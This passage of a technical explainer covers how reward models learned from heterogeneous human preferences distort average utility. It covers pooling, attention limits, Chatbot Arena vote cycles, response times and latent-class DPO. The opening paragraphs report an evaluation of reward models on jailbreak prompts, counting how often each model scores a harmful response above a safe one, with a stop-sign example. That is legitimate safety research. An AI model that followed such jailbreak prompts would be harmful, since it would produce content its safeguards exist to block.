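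Siththaranjan and colleagues then tested the reward models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into doing something harmful. They collected 187 pairs of responses to such prompts, one safe and one harmful in each pair, and counted how often each reward model scored the harmful response higher. They also measured how often each model agreed with human judgments of helpfulness on ordinary prompts. All the models were versions of LLaMA-2-7B.

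| Reward model | Labels | Scores harmful response higher | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Combined | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| DPL, normal, ranked by mean | Combined | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| DPL, normal, ranked by 1st percentile | Combined | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| DPL, ten scores, ranked by mean | Combined | 32.1% | 66.2% |
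| DPL, ten scores, ranked by 1st percentile | Combined | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The standard pooled model falls between the two specialists. DPL on its own is slightly worse than the standard model, and it helps only when the developer ranks responses by a very low percentile of their distribution, which reflects how bad each response might be. For example, one prompt asked for a Wikipedia-style article on the tools needed to cut down a stop sign. The harmful answer had a higher mean than the refusal but a much wider spread, so its low percentile was below the refusal's. The drop from 25.1% to 13.4% is a difference of 22 of the 187 pairs and probably a real improvement, but the drop to 20.3% is a difference of only nine pairs and could be chance.

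Ranking responses by their worst case helps against jailbreaks, but it can hurt minorities. Siththaranjan and colleagues open their paper with a college-advice chatbot whose customers are mostly well off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a form of aid for low-income students. Suppose the information is worth 5 to the poorest 20% of students and −0.5 to everyone else, and leaving it out is worth 0 to everyone. Including it has an average utility of +0.6, yet 80% of the votes go against it. Ranking by the worst case would also leave it out, because its first-percentile utility is −0.5, which is below 0.

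DPL also can't show who disagrees with whom, because it estimates a separate distribution for each option. It can detect that some people love one response and some love another, but not whether they are the same people. Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues (2024), who point out this limitation in *Pareto-Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context*, consider it a smaller problem for single chatbot responses than for tasks that involve a series of connected decisions. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) still credits DPL with an important change of outlook, because it treats disagreement as part of what a model should learn instead of as noise to average away.

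### Pooling the three groups

The Borda theorem describes how a pooled model ranks responses, but not how it trades one attribute against another. The three-group example shows how pooling affects this trade-off. In that example, 40% of annotators have weights of (3, 1), 40% have (0, 1) and 20% have (3, 0).

When two responses differ only in accuracy, the 60% who consider accuracy choose the accurate one 95.3% of the time and the rest toss a coin. The pooled share is

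$$0.6 \times 0.953 + 0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.772, \qquad \log\frac{0.772}{0.228} = 1.22.$$

When the responses differ only in style, the pooled share of choices for the polished one is $0.8 \times 0.731 + 0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.685$, which gives log-odds of 0.78. The Bradley–Terry model equates log-odds with differences in reward, so a model fitted to these pairs gives accuracy 1.57 times the weight of style. The annotators' average weights are 1.8 for accuracy and 0.8 for style, a ratio of 2.25, and the ratio is 3 for those who attend to both attributes.

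People who attend to both accuracy and style would give up a third of a unit of accuracy for one unit of style. The figure is 0.44 units under the average weights and 0.64 under the pooled model.

The ratio of the accuracy weight to the style weight falls from 3 to 2.25 because more people ignore accuracy than style. It falls further, to 1.57, because of the shape of the logistic curve. Someone with a weight of 3 cares three times as much as someone with a weight of 1, but chooses the better response 95% of the time instead of 73%, which is only about twice as far above chance. Pooling therefore shrinks the weight on accuracy from 1.8 to 1.22 and hardly changes the weight on style.

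The exact ratio depends on which pairs the annotators saw. When they compare an accurate, plain response with an inaccurate, polished one, the two log-odds above predict that 61% will choose the accurate response, but 65% do. No single reward can reproduce all three shares. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) analyse the general form of this limit in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*. A linear reward fitted equally to all six pairs of the four possible responses has weights of 1.26 on accuracy and 0.72 on polish, a ratio of 1.74, which is still well short of 2.25.

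In this population, the pooled model at least ranks the four responses correctly: accurate and polished first, then accurate and plain, then inaccurate and polished, and finally inaccurate and plain.

### Strong weights count for less

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, derive a general formula for this distortion. Let $x$ be the list of attribute differences between two responses, $\beta$ one annotator's weights, and $b$ the weights of the pooled fit. At the minimum of the logistic loss, the fitted choices match the real ones on average, after multiplying each by the attribute differences:

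$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[x\,\sigma(b \cdot x)\big] = \mathbb{E}_\beta\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[x\,\sigma(\beta \cdot x)\big].$$

Now suppose the differences are Gaussian, with mean zero and covariance matrix $\Sigma$. Stein's lemma says that for any smooth, well-behaved function $g$,

$$\mathbb{E}[x\,g(x)] = \Sigma\,\mathbb{E}[\nabla g(x)].$$

With one attribute and unit variance, this is integration by parts. The normal density $\varphi$ satisfies $\varphi'(x) = -x\varphi(x)$, so $\int x\,g(x)\,\varphi(x)\,dx = \int g'(x)\,\varphi(x)\,dx$. The gradient of $\sigma(\beta \cdot x)$ is $\sigma'(\beta \cdot x)\,\beta$. Applying the lemma to both sides gives

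$$\Sigma\, b\;\mathbb{E}_x[\sigma'(b \cdot x)] = \Sigma\;\mathbb{E}_\beta\big[w(\beta)\,\beta\big], \qquad w(\beta) = \mathbb{E}_x[\sigma'(\beta \cdot x)].$$

As long as no attribute difference is just a combination of the others, $\Sigma$ cancels. The average on the left is a positive number, so it affects the size of $b$ but not its direction, and

$$b \propto \mathbb{E}_\beta\big[w(\beta)\,\beta\big].$$

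The pooled weights are a weighted average of everyone's weights, in which $w$ measures each person's influence. Since $\sigma' = \sigma(1-\sigma)$, which is the variance of a yes-or-no choice, $w$ is larger for people whose choices are harder to predict. It reaches its maximum of 0.25 for someone who chooses at random, and falls towards zero as a person's weights grow and their choices become more consistent.

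If accuracy and style vary independently with unit variance, $w$ is 0.207 for annotators who attend only to style, 0.115 for those who attend only to accuracy, and 0.110 for those who weigh both. Per unit of weight, an annotator who attends only to style has almost twice the influence of one who weighs both. The formula gives a pooled ratio of 1.59 for the three groups, close to the 1.57 from single-attribute pairs, even though zeros and ones are far from Gaussian.

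Aouad and colleagues also measured the pooled model's error in a simulation. They used 200 "digital twins", language-model personas built from long interviews with real Americans, and asked GPT-4o-mini how likely each persona was to prefer one response over the other in 43,834 pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness data. They summarised each persona as a list of 2,880 weights. The pooled model's weights pointed 63° away from the personas' average weights and gave the opposite ranking in 12% of pairs. When they exaggerated the differences between personas, the errors rose to 74° and 18%.

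An angle of 63° would reverse 35% of pairs if responses varied equally in every direction, so most of the error must concern features on which these responses rarely differ. Some of it may also be sampling error, because there are many weights to estimate. Sampling error can't explain all of it, though, because a different loss function, which Aouad and colleagues call the sign estimator, cut the angle to 41° with the same labels.

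### Two groups and a wrong ranking

In the three-group example, pooling distorts the trade-off but not the ranking. A different population can reverse the ranking as well. Suppose 30% of annotators attend only to accuracy, with weights (3, 0), and 70% attend only to style, with weights (0, 1). The average weights are 0.9 on accuracy and 0.7 on style, so an accurate plain response is better than an inaccurate polished one by 0.2 on average. The share who choose it is

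$$0.3\,\sigma(3) + 0.7\,\sigma(-1) = 0.286 + 0.188 = 0.474.$$

Only 47.4% of labels favour the accurate plain response over the inaccurate polished one, even though the plain one has the higher average utility. Borda scores rank the two the same way. The accurate plain response wins 48% of its comparisons against the other three possible responses, and the inaccurate polished one wins 52%.

The Gaussian formula leads to the same mistake. It multiplies the average weight on accuracy by 0.115 and the average weight on style by 0.207, which gives pooled weights in a ratio of about 0.10 to 0.14.

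| Ratio of accuracy weight to style weight | Three groups | Two groups |
|---|---|---|
| Average weights | 2.25 | 1.29 |
| Pooled, from single-attribute pairs | 1.57 | 0.83 |
| Pooled, Gaussian formula | 1.59 | 0.71 |

Optimising a policy makes the mistake larger. Suppose these two responses are the only ones available and $\tau = 0.1$. Training the policy on average utility would multiply the odds of giving the accurate response by 7.4, whereas training it on the pooled reward would divide them by 2.8.

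Making the minority care more about accuracy would not fix this. If their weight on it rose from 3 to 300, they would choose the accurate response every time, but its share would still be only 48.8%. Aouad and colleagues make the same point with a population in which 70% mildly prefer one option and 30% detest it. The pooled model picks that option no matter how much the 30% would suffer.

### When pooling does no harm

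The distortion in a pooled model comes from combining people whose preferences differ in strength as well as in direction. People who ignore different attributes don't necessarily cause it. If the two groups had weights of (2, 0) and (0, 2), they would have equal influence in the Gaussian formula, and the pooled ratio would match the average one.

Differences in strength alone are also fairly harmless. If everyone trades accuracy against style at the same rate but some people answer more carelessly, the Gaussian formula gives the correct ratio. People who ignore everything have the greatest possible $w$, but their weights are zero, so they only shrink the pooled weights. Allowing for such respondents did change willingness to pay in the Sarasota Bay survey, but that survey offered three options and a few fixed levels of each attribute, so the formula doesn't directly apply.

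Pooling comes close to the average when all the weights are small, because the logistic curve is nearly straight near zero. With weights a tenth as large, the two groups would choose the accurate response 50.5% of the time, and the pooled model would rank it first.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the pooled ranking matches average utility if people's departures from the average are independent and identically distributed across responses. Ignoring an attribute violates this condition, though random misjudgments might satisfy it. Someone who ignores accuracy undervalues every accurate response, so her departures from the average are correlated.

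A pooled reward model can favor style even when people's preferences about it cancel out on average. Aouad and colleagues imagine a population in which half the people give accuracy and style weights of (2, −1) and the other half give them (0, 1). The average weight on style is zero. But the half who like style have weaker preferences overall and therefore more influence, so by the Gaussian formula the pooled model gives style about 23% as much weight as accuracy.

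Pooling does little damage when the prompt indicates which attributes matter, as in the original HH-RLHF data, because a reward model can learn that harm matters for one kind of question and helpfulness for another. But it can't tell from the prompt whether an annotator checks facts.

### Missing the average, and representing no one

Critics of pooled reward models make two complaints that are easy to confuse. Aouad and colleagues complain that the model fails to estimate average utility. Others complain that even a correct average may not match any one person's preferences.

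A pooled reward model misses the average utility partly because the labels don't contain enough information to recover it. The two groups together choose the accurate response 47.4% of the time, and so would a population in which everyone slightly preferred the polished response, by 0.104 in utility. The accurate response has the higher average utility only in the two-group population, but no method could tell the populations apart from single anonymous answers about this pair. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) adds that developers can't sort users into groups if the users are unlabelled and may have made only one comparison each. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) therefore asks how many times each user would have to repeat a comparison to make the average recoverable.

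Average utility is also a debatable target. The figure of +0.2 rests on the assumption that a weight of 3 for one person represents three times as much benefit as a weight of 1 for another. But hesitation makes people's weights smaller in a logit, so the style group may care just as deeply and find the choice harder. Siththaranjan and colleagues acknowledge that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous, and counting each label equally partly protects against that.

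It also matters why the style group ignored accuracy, as it did for the health service managers. If the group ignored the facts only to save time, and would otherwise give accuracy a weight of 3, the accurate response would be better by 2.3 on average, not 0.2, even though the labels would be the same.

Better estimation does not answer the complaint that an average represents no one. Weights of 0.9 and 0.7 describe neither group. *PEBS* (2026) makes this criticism of reward models that pool annotators who use a rating scale differently, and Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues note that the single most likely reward function is often not the best one for any individual. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues that the problem grows with the number of attributes, because a person can be in the minority on formality, detail and style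 at once. If 30% of people were independently in the minority on each of three attributes, only about 34% would be in the majority on all three.

Addressing one complaint can make the other worse. With the two groups, a model that maximised average utility would give everyone the accurate plain response, though 70% of people would prefer the other response.

When annotators ignore attributes, though, average weights that match no annotator can still lead to a response that suits all of them. In the two-group example, nobody dislikes accuracy or polish, so both groups rank an accurate, polished response first, as do the average weights and the pooled model. The groups conflict only when a model has to give up some of one attribute to get more of the other. If half the annotators liked polish and half distrusted it, no response would suit everyone.

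## Chatbot Arena votes: attention that changes from one comparison to the next

So far we have assumed that each annotator ignores the same attributes in every comparison, but in the food-choice survey described earlier, over half of the respondents changed which attributes they said they ignored during the survey. An annotator who never checks the dates in a history answer may still notice a wrong sum immediately. If her attention depends on the pair she is comparing, her answers may be impossible to reproduce with a single reward function, even if her preferences don't change.

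### Judging each pair on whatever stands out

Bower and Balzano (2020), in *Preference Modeling with Context-Dependent Salient Features*, assume that a person has one fixed set of weights but compares two items only on the attributes that differ most between them. If $S_{ij}$ is the set of the $t$ attributes with the largest differences between items $i$ and $j$, then

$$P(i \succ j) = \sigma\Big(\sum_{k \in S_{ij}} \beta_k\,(x_{ik} - x_{jk})\Big).$$

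When $t$ covers all the attributes, this is the ordinary logit. The person's true ranking uses all of them.

Suppose an annotator's weights are 0.5 on accuracy, 0.4 on style and 0.3 on brevity, and she looks only at the attribute with the largest difference ($t = 1$). She judges three invented responses, scored from 0 to 3 on each attribute:

| Response | Accuracy | Style | Brevity | Utility on all three |
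|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1.9 |
| Q | 0 | 3 | 1 | 1.5 |
| R | 1 | 0 | 3 | 1.4 |

Her choices form a cycle. P and Q differ most in accuracy, so she picks P 82% of the time. Q and R differ most in style, and she picks Q 77% of the time. R and P differ most in brevity, so she picks R 71% of the time, although by her own weights P is the best response and R the worst.

Models that allow such cycles are usually hard to fit. In *Social Choice Random Utility Models of Intransitive Pairwise Comparisons*, Makhijani and Ugander (2018) prove that a model can't produce a majority cycle if it describes each item by a list of scores and its log-likelihood is concave, meaning that any local maximum is also the best fit overall. To see why, suppose P usually beats Q, Q usually beats R, and R usually beats P, and average the scores across these three comparisons. Concavity implies that the first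 item in the averaged comparison wins more than half the time. But both items in that comparison are the average of P, Q and R, so each must win exactly half the time, which is a contradiction. The result doesn't apply to Bower and Balzano's method because they estimate weights, not scores for items. They use logistic regression with the ignored differences set to zero, which requires knowing the attributes and the rule that selects them.

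Bower and Balzano tested the model on judgments of how compact American legislative districts are, a quality people recognise more easily than they define. The training data had 5,150 comparisons of 94 pairs. They then checked the fitted ranking against seven sets of rankings in which people had ordered several districts at once. In six of the seven sets, the model's ranking agreed with people's rankings better than the ordinary logit's did. In one of those six, the average correlation was 0.48, compared with 0.20 for the logit.

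In one trio, people chose district A over B every time and B over C 67% of the time, but A over C only 70% of the time. Under a single reward, A would beat C at least as often as it beats B. Bower and Balzano found a violation of this kind in 17 of the 48 trios they could check, but no majority cycles. Some of the 17 are probably noise, since each pair had about 55 judgments on average, which gives a share of 70% a standard error of six percentage points.

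The model predicted no better than the ordinary logit on a second dataset, in which people said which of two shoes looked more open, pointy, sporty or comfortable.

Fu and Li (2025), in *Generalization Issues in Conjoint Experiment*, tried to change the contrasts directly. They asked 1,200 Americans to choose between pairs of political candidates, and the estimated effect of a candidate's gender fell from 0.15 with two attributes to −0.08 with eight and −0.02 with ten. They then repeated the experiment with another 1,200 people, keeping the differences between candidates small, so that a candidate aged 52 could only face one aged 40 or 60. The gender effect stayed positive, as expected if large contrasts in other attributes had been drawing weight away from gender. But the new estimates vary a lot (0.45 with two attributes, 0.10 with eight, 0.27 with ten).

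### Hard because close, or hard because hidden

Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, leaves the individual attributes out and lets attention multiply the whole difference in reward. For responses $i$ and $j$, the log-odds of choosing $i$ are

$$\ell_{ij} = d_{ij} + a_{ij}\,(R_i - R_j), \qquad a_{ij} \ge 0.$$

$R$ is the reward people would assign after considering everything relevant, and $a_{ij}$ is the attention they pay to this pair. The default $d_{ij}$ is a bias, unrelated to $R$, towards one response, perhaps because it comes first or has an eye-catching format. The equation's form comes from the economic theory of rational inattention, in which people learn more only when the benefit outweighs the effort.

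Ignoring one attribute can change both attention and the default. An annotator who gives accuracy a weight of 3 and style a weight of 1 might overlook accuracy when comparing an accurate, plain response with an inaccurate, polished one. The true difference in favor of the accurate response is 2, but her log-odds of choosing it are −1. No positive multiplier turns 2 into −1, so in Xing's terms her attention is zero and her preference for polish becomes a default of −1.

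Xing's main concern is that a nearly even vote can mean either that the responses are about equally good or that one is much better in a way people rarely notice. A true difference of 0.2 with attention of 1 and a true difference of 4 with attention of 0.05 both give log-odds of 0.2, or a 55% vote. Bradley–Terry treats both as small differences in reward. The second case could easily arise when a fluent answer contains a subtle but dangerous mistake.

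Making up for low attention takes many more labels, because the information in each label falls with the square of attention. With a true difference of 4 and full attention, one label would identify the better response 98% of the time. With attention of 0.05, a majority vote would need about 270 labels to be right 95% of the time.

### Adding up log-odds around a cycle

If a single reward explains the choices, each log-odds is a difference in reward, and the differences around any closed loop cancel:

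$$\ell_{AB} + \ell_{BC} + \ell_{CA} = (r_A - r_B) + (r_B - r_C) + (r_C - r_A) = 0.$$

Conversely, if the log-odds around every loop sum to zero, some scalar reward fits the choice probabilities. One can find the rewards by setting one response's reward to zero and adding log-odds along any path to each of the others, since all paths give the same answer. Xing uses this condition to test whether a scalar reward exists. Equal attention to every pair passes the test because it only rescales the reward. A consistent default, such as a fixed bonus for polish, also passes, even though it can rank the wrong response first.

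Choices can fail the test without any majority cycle. In Xing's example, A, B and C have true rewards of 2, 1 and 0. People easily see that B beats C, but they barely notice what makes A better than either. Suppose the log-odds are 0.4 for A over B, 0.4 for A over C and 2 for B over C, or votes of 60%, 60% and 88%. The majority is right in every pair, but the log-odds around the loop sum to $0.4 + 2 - 0.4 = 2$.

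A Bradley–Terry model fitted to equal numbers of all three comparisons gives A a reward of 0.98, B 1.11 and C 0. It ranks B, the second-best response, first because B's easy win over C counts for more than A's two narrow wins, as the Borda theorem implies. Xing shows that when preferences are weak, the fit is approximately a least-squares projection, which finds the log-odds closest to the observed ones among all those that some reward could produce, weighting each pair by how often people compared it. The ranking can therefore depend on which comparisons the developer collected. If people compared A with B twice as often as they compared each of the other pairs, A's fitted reward would exceed B's by about 0.09.

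### Fixed differences fail the same test

The three-group example has no changing attention at all, yet it fails too. Start with an accurate plain response, move to an inaccurate plain one, then to an inaccurate polished one, and return to the start. The pooled log-odds are 1.22 for accurate over inaccurate, −0.78 for plain over polished, and −0.62 for the inaccurate polished response over the accurate plain one:

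$$1.22 - 0.78 - 0.62 = -0.18.$$

Each annotator's own log-odds on the three pairs sum to zero. For someone with weights of 3 and 1, they are 3, −1 and −2. The −0.18 comes entirely from averaging probabilities across people who ignore different attributes. Detecting it at two standard errors would take about 1,800 labels on each pair.

Fixed differences between annotators can also produce a majority cycle. Suppose a third of annotators judge P, Q and R only on accuracy, a third only on style and a third only on brevity, each with a weight of 1. Then 55% prefer Q to P, 55% prefer P to R and 55% prefer R to Q. This cycle runs in the opposite direction from the earlier one, but the direction of a cycle in pooled votes doesn't indicate which cause produced it.

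One could separate the causes by asking the same person about all three pairs many times. If her weights are fixed, her log-odds will sum to zero apart from noise. The log-odds of the annotator who judged each pair on its most striking attribute sum to 3.6, so perhaps ten answers per pair would be enough to detect this, provided she didn't remember her earlier answers.

### Fifteen thousand Arena votes

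Xing looked for cycles in votes from Chatbot Arena, the website that later became LMArena. Visitors can pick one of two answers, vote for a tie, or vote that "both are bad" (*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, 2026).

The data covered 57,477 of these contests between 64 models. Xing dropped ties, which made up 31%, and pairs of models with fewer than 100 decisive votes. This left 32 models, 74 pairs and 15,001 votes. Xing then split the log-odds into the part that one score per model can explain and a cyclic remainder, and measured each part by its weighted sum of squares.

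The cyclic part was 4.2% of the total. Some of that is sampling noise, because even votes that follow Bradley–Terry perfectly will have some cyclic part in a finite sample. In 2,000 simulated datasets with one true score per model, the cyclic part averaged 2.5%, and it reached 4.2% in about 0.8% of them. The cycles are therefore probably real, but they are small. After correcting for noise, Xing estimates that a single score loses 0.0013 bits per vote, which corresponds to an error of about two percentage points in predicted shares.

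The result also depends somewhat on how ties are counted. Counting a tie as half a win for each side raises the *p*-value from 0.008 to 0.06. Xing's theory suggests that cycles should be largest where answers are hardest to judge, and they were largest for coding prompts (8.1%, against 4.5% expected from noise). But that difference could be due to chance ($p = 0.088$), and mathematical prompts, which are also not easy to judge, showed no excess over noise.

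Tang, Wang and Jin (2025) also rejected Bradley–Terry in *Is Elo Rating Reliable?*, using 1.49 million Arena contests between 129 models, though only after a simpler test had failed to reject it. The cycles hardly matter, at least for a leaderboard, because a rating system with one score per model still predicted the next vote about as well as a system that allows cycles. Their average losses were 0.6607 and 0.6611, where lower is better and giving each model a 50% chance yields 0.693.

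Changing attention is only one of several explanations for these cycles. Each log-odds in Xing's analysis averages over many people and many prompts. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) reports that Arena votes vary strongly by language, task and date. Grok-4, for example, ranks among the top five models overall but 52nd on votes in Afro-Asiatic languages. If the mix of voters differs from one pair of models to another, cycles can appear even when every voter attends to every attribute.

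Individual voters may also disagree a great deal. *SlopBench* (2026) cites work by Garbacea and others, who ranked models separately for each of 115 voters. These rankings had an average correlation of only 0.04 with the overall ranking. A different rating method raised the correlation to 0.43, so fitting a ranking to one person's votes may account for much of the apparent disagreement.

*Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) reports that a single score per model gives the wrong odds when two related models, such as two versions of the same system, are compared. Voters may judge relatives mainly on the few things that differ, as in Bower and Balzano's model, or the random errors in judging relatives may be correlated. The paper's results can't distinguish these explanations or rule out that voters differ over attributes the relatives share. Xing likewise concludes only that a single score per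 model doesn't fit the votes, not that limited attention is the reason.

The cycles are also among chatbots, whereas a reward model scores individual responses to a given prompt. Two chatbots can be part of a cycle because one is better at code and the other at poetry, even if the answers to each question form no cycle.

### Why labels can't separate reward, attention and defaults

With unlimited labels, a developer would know $\ell_{ij}$ exactly for every pair. But that is one number per pair, and Xing's equation has three unknown quantities behind it. For any rewards $v$ and any attention one cares to assume, the defaults

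$$d_{ij} = \ell_{ij} - a_{ij}\,(v_i - v_j)$$

reproduce the choices perfectly. Someone who insisted that C was the best response in Xing's example could say that annotators had paid no attention and that their votes were all default. No vote could refute this. Neither a larger reward model nor one with an explicit cyclic part, like the one that *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) proposes, removes the ambiguity, because both only describe the votes.

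*What Wins a Vote?* (2026) reports that this problem came up in 2024, when Li and others added response length and formatting to the Arena ranking model and the ranking changed. They could not determine whether style had biased the voters (in Xing's terms, an effect of the default) or was part of what made an answer good (an effect of the reward).

With further assumptions, the votes can tell us more about the rewards. If there are no defaults, each majority must favour the better response, so the votes show which response in any pair is better, but not by how much. A majority cycle would then be impossible, so finding one would refute the assumption. If attention is also equal across pairs, Bradley–Terry recovers the rewards up to scale. Bower and Balzano let attention vary but can still recover the weights, because they assume that everyone chooses attributes by the same known rule and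 that the comparisons together cover every attribute. Whether latent-class models can find groups that follow different rules is a separate identification question.

### Response times and gaze

Recording how long people take to answer takes almost no effort. Xing illustrates its value with an experiment by Tavares, Perona and Rangel in which 25 people made 31,854 choices about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. The experimenters set the angles, so the true difference is known. People took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. A single response time carries 0.035 bits of information about the size of the difference, compared with 0.0001 bits for a single choice. That is still very little, but the information adds up over many answers.

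The participants also differed in how strongly they responded to the same difference. The slope of the logistic curve, which reflects attention, eyesight and effort together, varied sixfold, from 0.45 to 2.70.

People were also more likely to choose the bar they looked at longer. For a given true difference, looking at one bar for an extra second was associated with a 0.91 increase in the log-odds of choosing it, enough to raise an even chance to 71%. Xing compares this to a default, but people may also look longer at a bar because they are already about to choose it.

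*Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) shows how to use response times in preference learning. It uses the drift-diffusion model from psychology, in which noisy evidence builds up at an average speed $v$, the difference in utility, until it reaches a boundary at $b$ or $-b$. The log-odds of the choice are $2bv$, and the average response time is $\frac{b}{v}\tanh(bv)$. If everyone has the same boundary, choices and times together identify average utility, even when each anonymous annotator gives only one answer.

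Response times could correct the wrong ranking in the two-group example. With a shared boundary of 1, the accuracy group would take about two thirds as long to decide as the style group, and its faster votes would indicate a stronger preference. The gain on real data was modest. Echenique and colleagues reanalysed 13,793 choices between a smaller payment now and a larger one later, and found that using response times raised the similarity between the estimated and actual average weights from about 0.994 to 0.998, where 1 is a perfect match.

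The shared boundary is a strong assumption, because people who ignore attributes to save effort probably also stop sooner. Echenique and colleagues acknowledge that caution may vary between annotators and over time. Even if the assumption holds, the method averages the utilities behind people's choices, so someone who overlooked accuracy still contributes a weight of zero for accuracy.

Response times are better for detecting haste than for detecting differences that annotators miss. Two annotators could both have log-odds of 0.2, one because she decides carefully between nearly equal responses ($b = 1$, $v = 0.1$) and the other because he barely glances at a pair with five times the difference ($b = 0.2$, $v = 0.5$). The careful annotator takes 25 times as long on average, so the two are easy to tell apart. But a third annotator might read just as carefully and still miss a serious error.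 Her evidence would also build up slowly, so her times would look like the first annotator's. The experiment with the bars doesn't test this case, because the larger differences were also easier to see.

To find hidden differences, researchers have to change what people notice. In *Context Matters*, Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu (2025) do something similar for robots. Someone may not care how close a robot arm passes to a cold stove but care a lot when the stove is hot. The researchers therefore ask people which of two situations better respects one feature, such as distance from the stove, and use separate questions to learn how much that feature matters compared with others. In simulations, their method needed a tenth as many preference questions as standard methods to reach the same accuracy.

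A developer could give a random half of annotators a fact-check of both chatbot responses. If 90% of that half preferred the accurate response, compared with 50% of the other annotators, the even split without the fact-check would have concealed a difference that people care about once they see it. The fact-check might also exaggerate how much they care, by drawing their attention to accuracy and away from everything else. Fu and Li found a similar pattern across 67 experiments on political candidates, in which the effect of gender tended to be larger when respondents saw fewer other attributes.

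## Sorting annotators into types: latent-class reward models and the third option

Suppose each annotator attends to the same attributes every time and belongs to one of a few types, as in the three-group example. Choice modellers would fit a latent-class model, as they did for the rail commuters, and AI researchers have recently built reward models on the same idea. Whether such a model can find the types depends more on what the developer asks each annotator to do than on the number of annotators.

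### One policy for each type

Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, adapted DPO to a population of hidden types. (Chidambaram and colleagues published the work in 2026.) Their method, EM-DPO, relies on expectation-maximization, a standard procedure for fitting models with an unobserved variable. If a developer knew each annotator's type, she could train one policy per type with ordinary DPO. If she had the policies, she could work out each annotator's probable type from the labels. She has neither, so the procedure alternates between the two:

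1. Make $K$ copies of the reference model, one per type, and give every type a share $\eta_k = 1/K$.
2. For each annotator $i$, calculate the probability that she belongs to type $k$, given all her labels:

$$\gamma_{ik} = \frac{\eta_k \prod_j P_k(y_{ij}^+ \succ y_{ij}^-)}{\sum_{l} \eta_l \prod_j P_l(y_{ij}^+ \succ y_{ij}^-)}.$$

3. Set each share $\eta_k$ to the average of $\gamma_{ik}$ over all annotators.
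4. Retrain every policy with DPO on everybody's labels, multiplying annotator $i$'s part of the loss for type $k$ by $\gamma_{ik}$.
5. Return to step 2. Chidambaram and colleagues ran five rounds.

Here $P_k$ is the Bradley–Terry probability with the reward that DPO reads off policy $k$.

In the two-group example, 30% of annotators attend only to accuracy and 70% only to style. Suppose the procedure has already found both policies, and an annotator prefers an accurate plain response to an inaccurate polished one. Accuracy types do so 95% of the time and style types 27%, so the probability that she is an accuracy type rises from 0.30 to 0.60. After three such choices, it is 0.95. In the next round, her labels count 0.95 towards the accuracy policy and 0.05 towards the style policy.

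If all the policies start out identical, every annotator has a $1/K$ probability of belonging to each type, so every policy trains on the same weighted labels and the policies stay identical. Chidambaram and colleagues therefore start by grouping annotators with k-means clustering, and acknowledge that the procedure is sensitive to the initial grouping.

The formula for $\gamma_{ik}$ also assumes that all types are equally likely to see a given prompt. This is reasonable if the developer assigns prompts at random. But on LMArena people write their own prompts, and their questions may reveal something about their type.

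After fitting the policies, Chidambaram and colleagues merge them into one with a min-max regret rule, which limits how much the worst-served type loses.

### One choice between two responses

A given kind of data identifies the distribution of weights if, with unlimited amounts of it, only one distribution would fit. Developers often have many annotators with very few labels each, so the extreme case is one binary label per person. Chidambaram and colleagues prove that such labels don't identify the distribution. Let $x$ now be the list of attribute differences between two responses. If half the annotators have weights $\beta$ and half have $-\beta$, the share who choose the first response is

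$$\tfrac12\,\sigma(\beta \cdot x) + \tfrac12\,\sigma(-\beta \cdot x) = \tfrac12,$$

because $\sigma(-z) = 1 - \sigma(z)$. The answer is the same for every $\beta$ and every pair. It is also the same if everyone ignores everything, so a million labels couldn't distinguish a bitterly divided population from an indifferent one.

*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) treats a related ambiguity as more basic. Disagreement in binary labels can come from lasting differences between people, from a forced choice that hides answers such as "about equal", or from both.

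### What the third option adds

Chidambaram and colleagues' proposed solution is to show each annotator three responses instead of two and ask for the best one. They rely on an econometrics theorem from *The random coefficients logit model is identified* (Fox, Kim and colleagues, 2012). Under certain conditions, one choice per person among three or more options identifies the whole distribution of weights.

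Two invented populations show why. In the first, 60% of annotators give accuracy a weight of 3 and 40% ignore it. In the second, 80% give it a weight of 3 and 20% give it a weight of −3, so they prefer errors. When one response is more accurate by $x$, the shares who choose it are

$$0.6\,\sigma(3x) + 0.4 \times \tfrac12 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.8\,\sigma(3x) + 0.2\,\big(1 - \sigma(3x)\big).$$

Both equal $0.6\,\sigma(3x) + 0.2$, so no pair of responses can distinguish the populations. Suppose annotators instead choose among three responses with accuracy scores of 1, 0.5 and 0. People who prefer accuracy usually pick the first and people who prefer errors usually pick the last, but both pick the middle one 17.5% of the time. People who ignore accuracy pick it a third of the time. The middle response therefore gets 23.9% of choices in the first population and 17.5% in the second. Detecting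 this difference at two standard errors would take about 180 choices. With weights of 1 and −1 instead of 3 and −3, the difference would shrink to about one percentage point, and detecting it would take roughly 8,000 choices.

The general reason is the shape of the logistic curve. Let $v = \beta \cdot x$ be the utility difference between one option and the others, which are all alike. For small differences, the chance of choosing it is

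$$\begin{aligned}
\text{two options:}\quad & \tfrac12 + \tfrac14\,\mathbb{E}[v] - \tfrac{1}{48}\,\mathbb{E}[v^3] + \dots\\
\text{three options:}\quad & \tfrac13 + \tfrac29\,\mathbb{E}[v] + \tfrac{1}{27}\,\mathbb{E}[v^2] - \dots
\end{aligned}$$

The logistic curve is symmetric around one half, so with two options the expansion of the choice probability has no even powers of $v$. Pairwise comparisons therefore reveal the average of $v$ and of $v^3$ but never of $v^2$, which is the same for $\beta$ and $-\beta$. With three options the expansion starts from one third, where the curve is not symmetric, so it includes even powers too.

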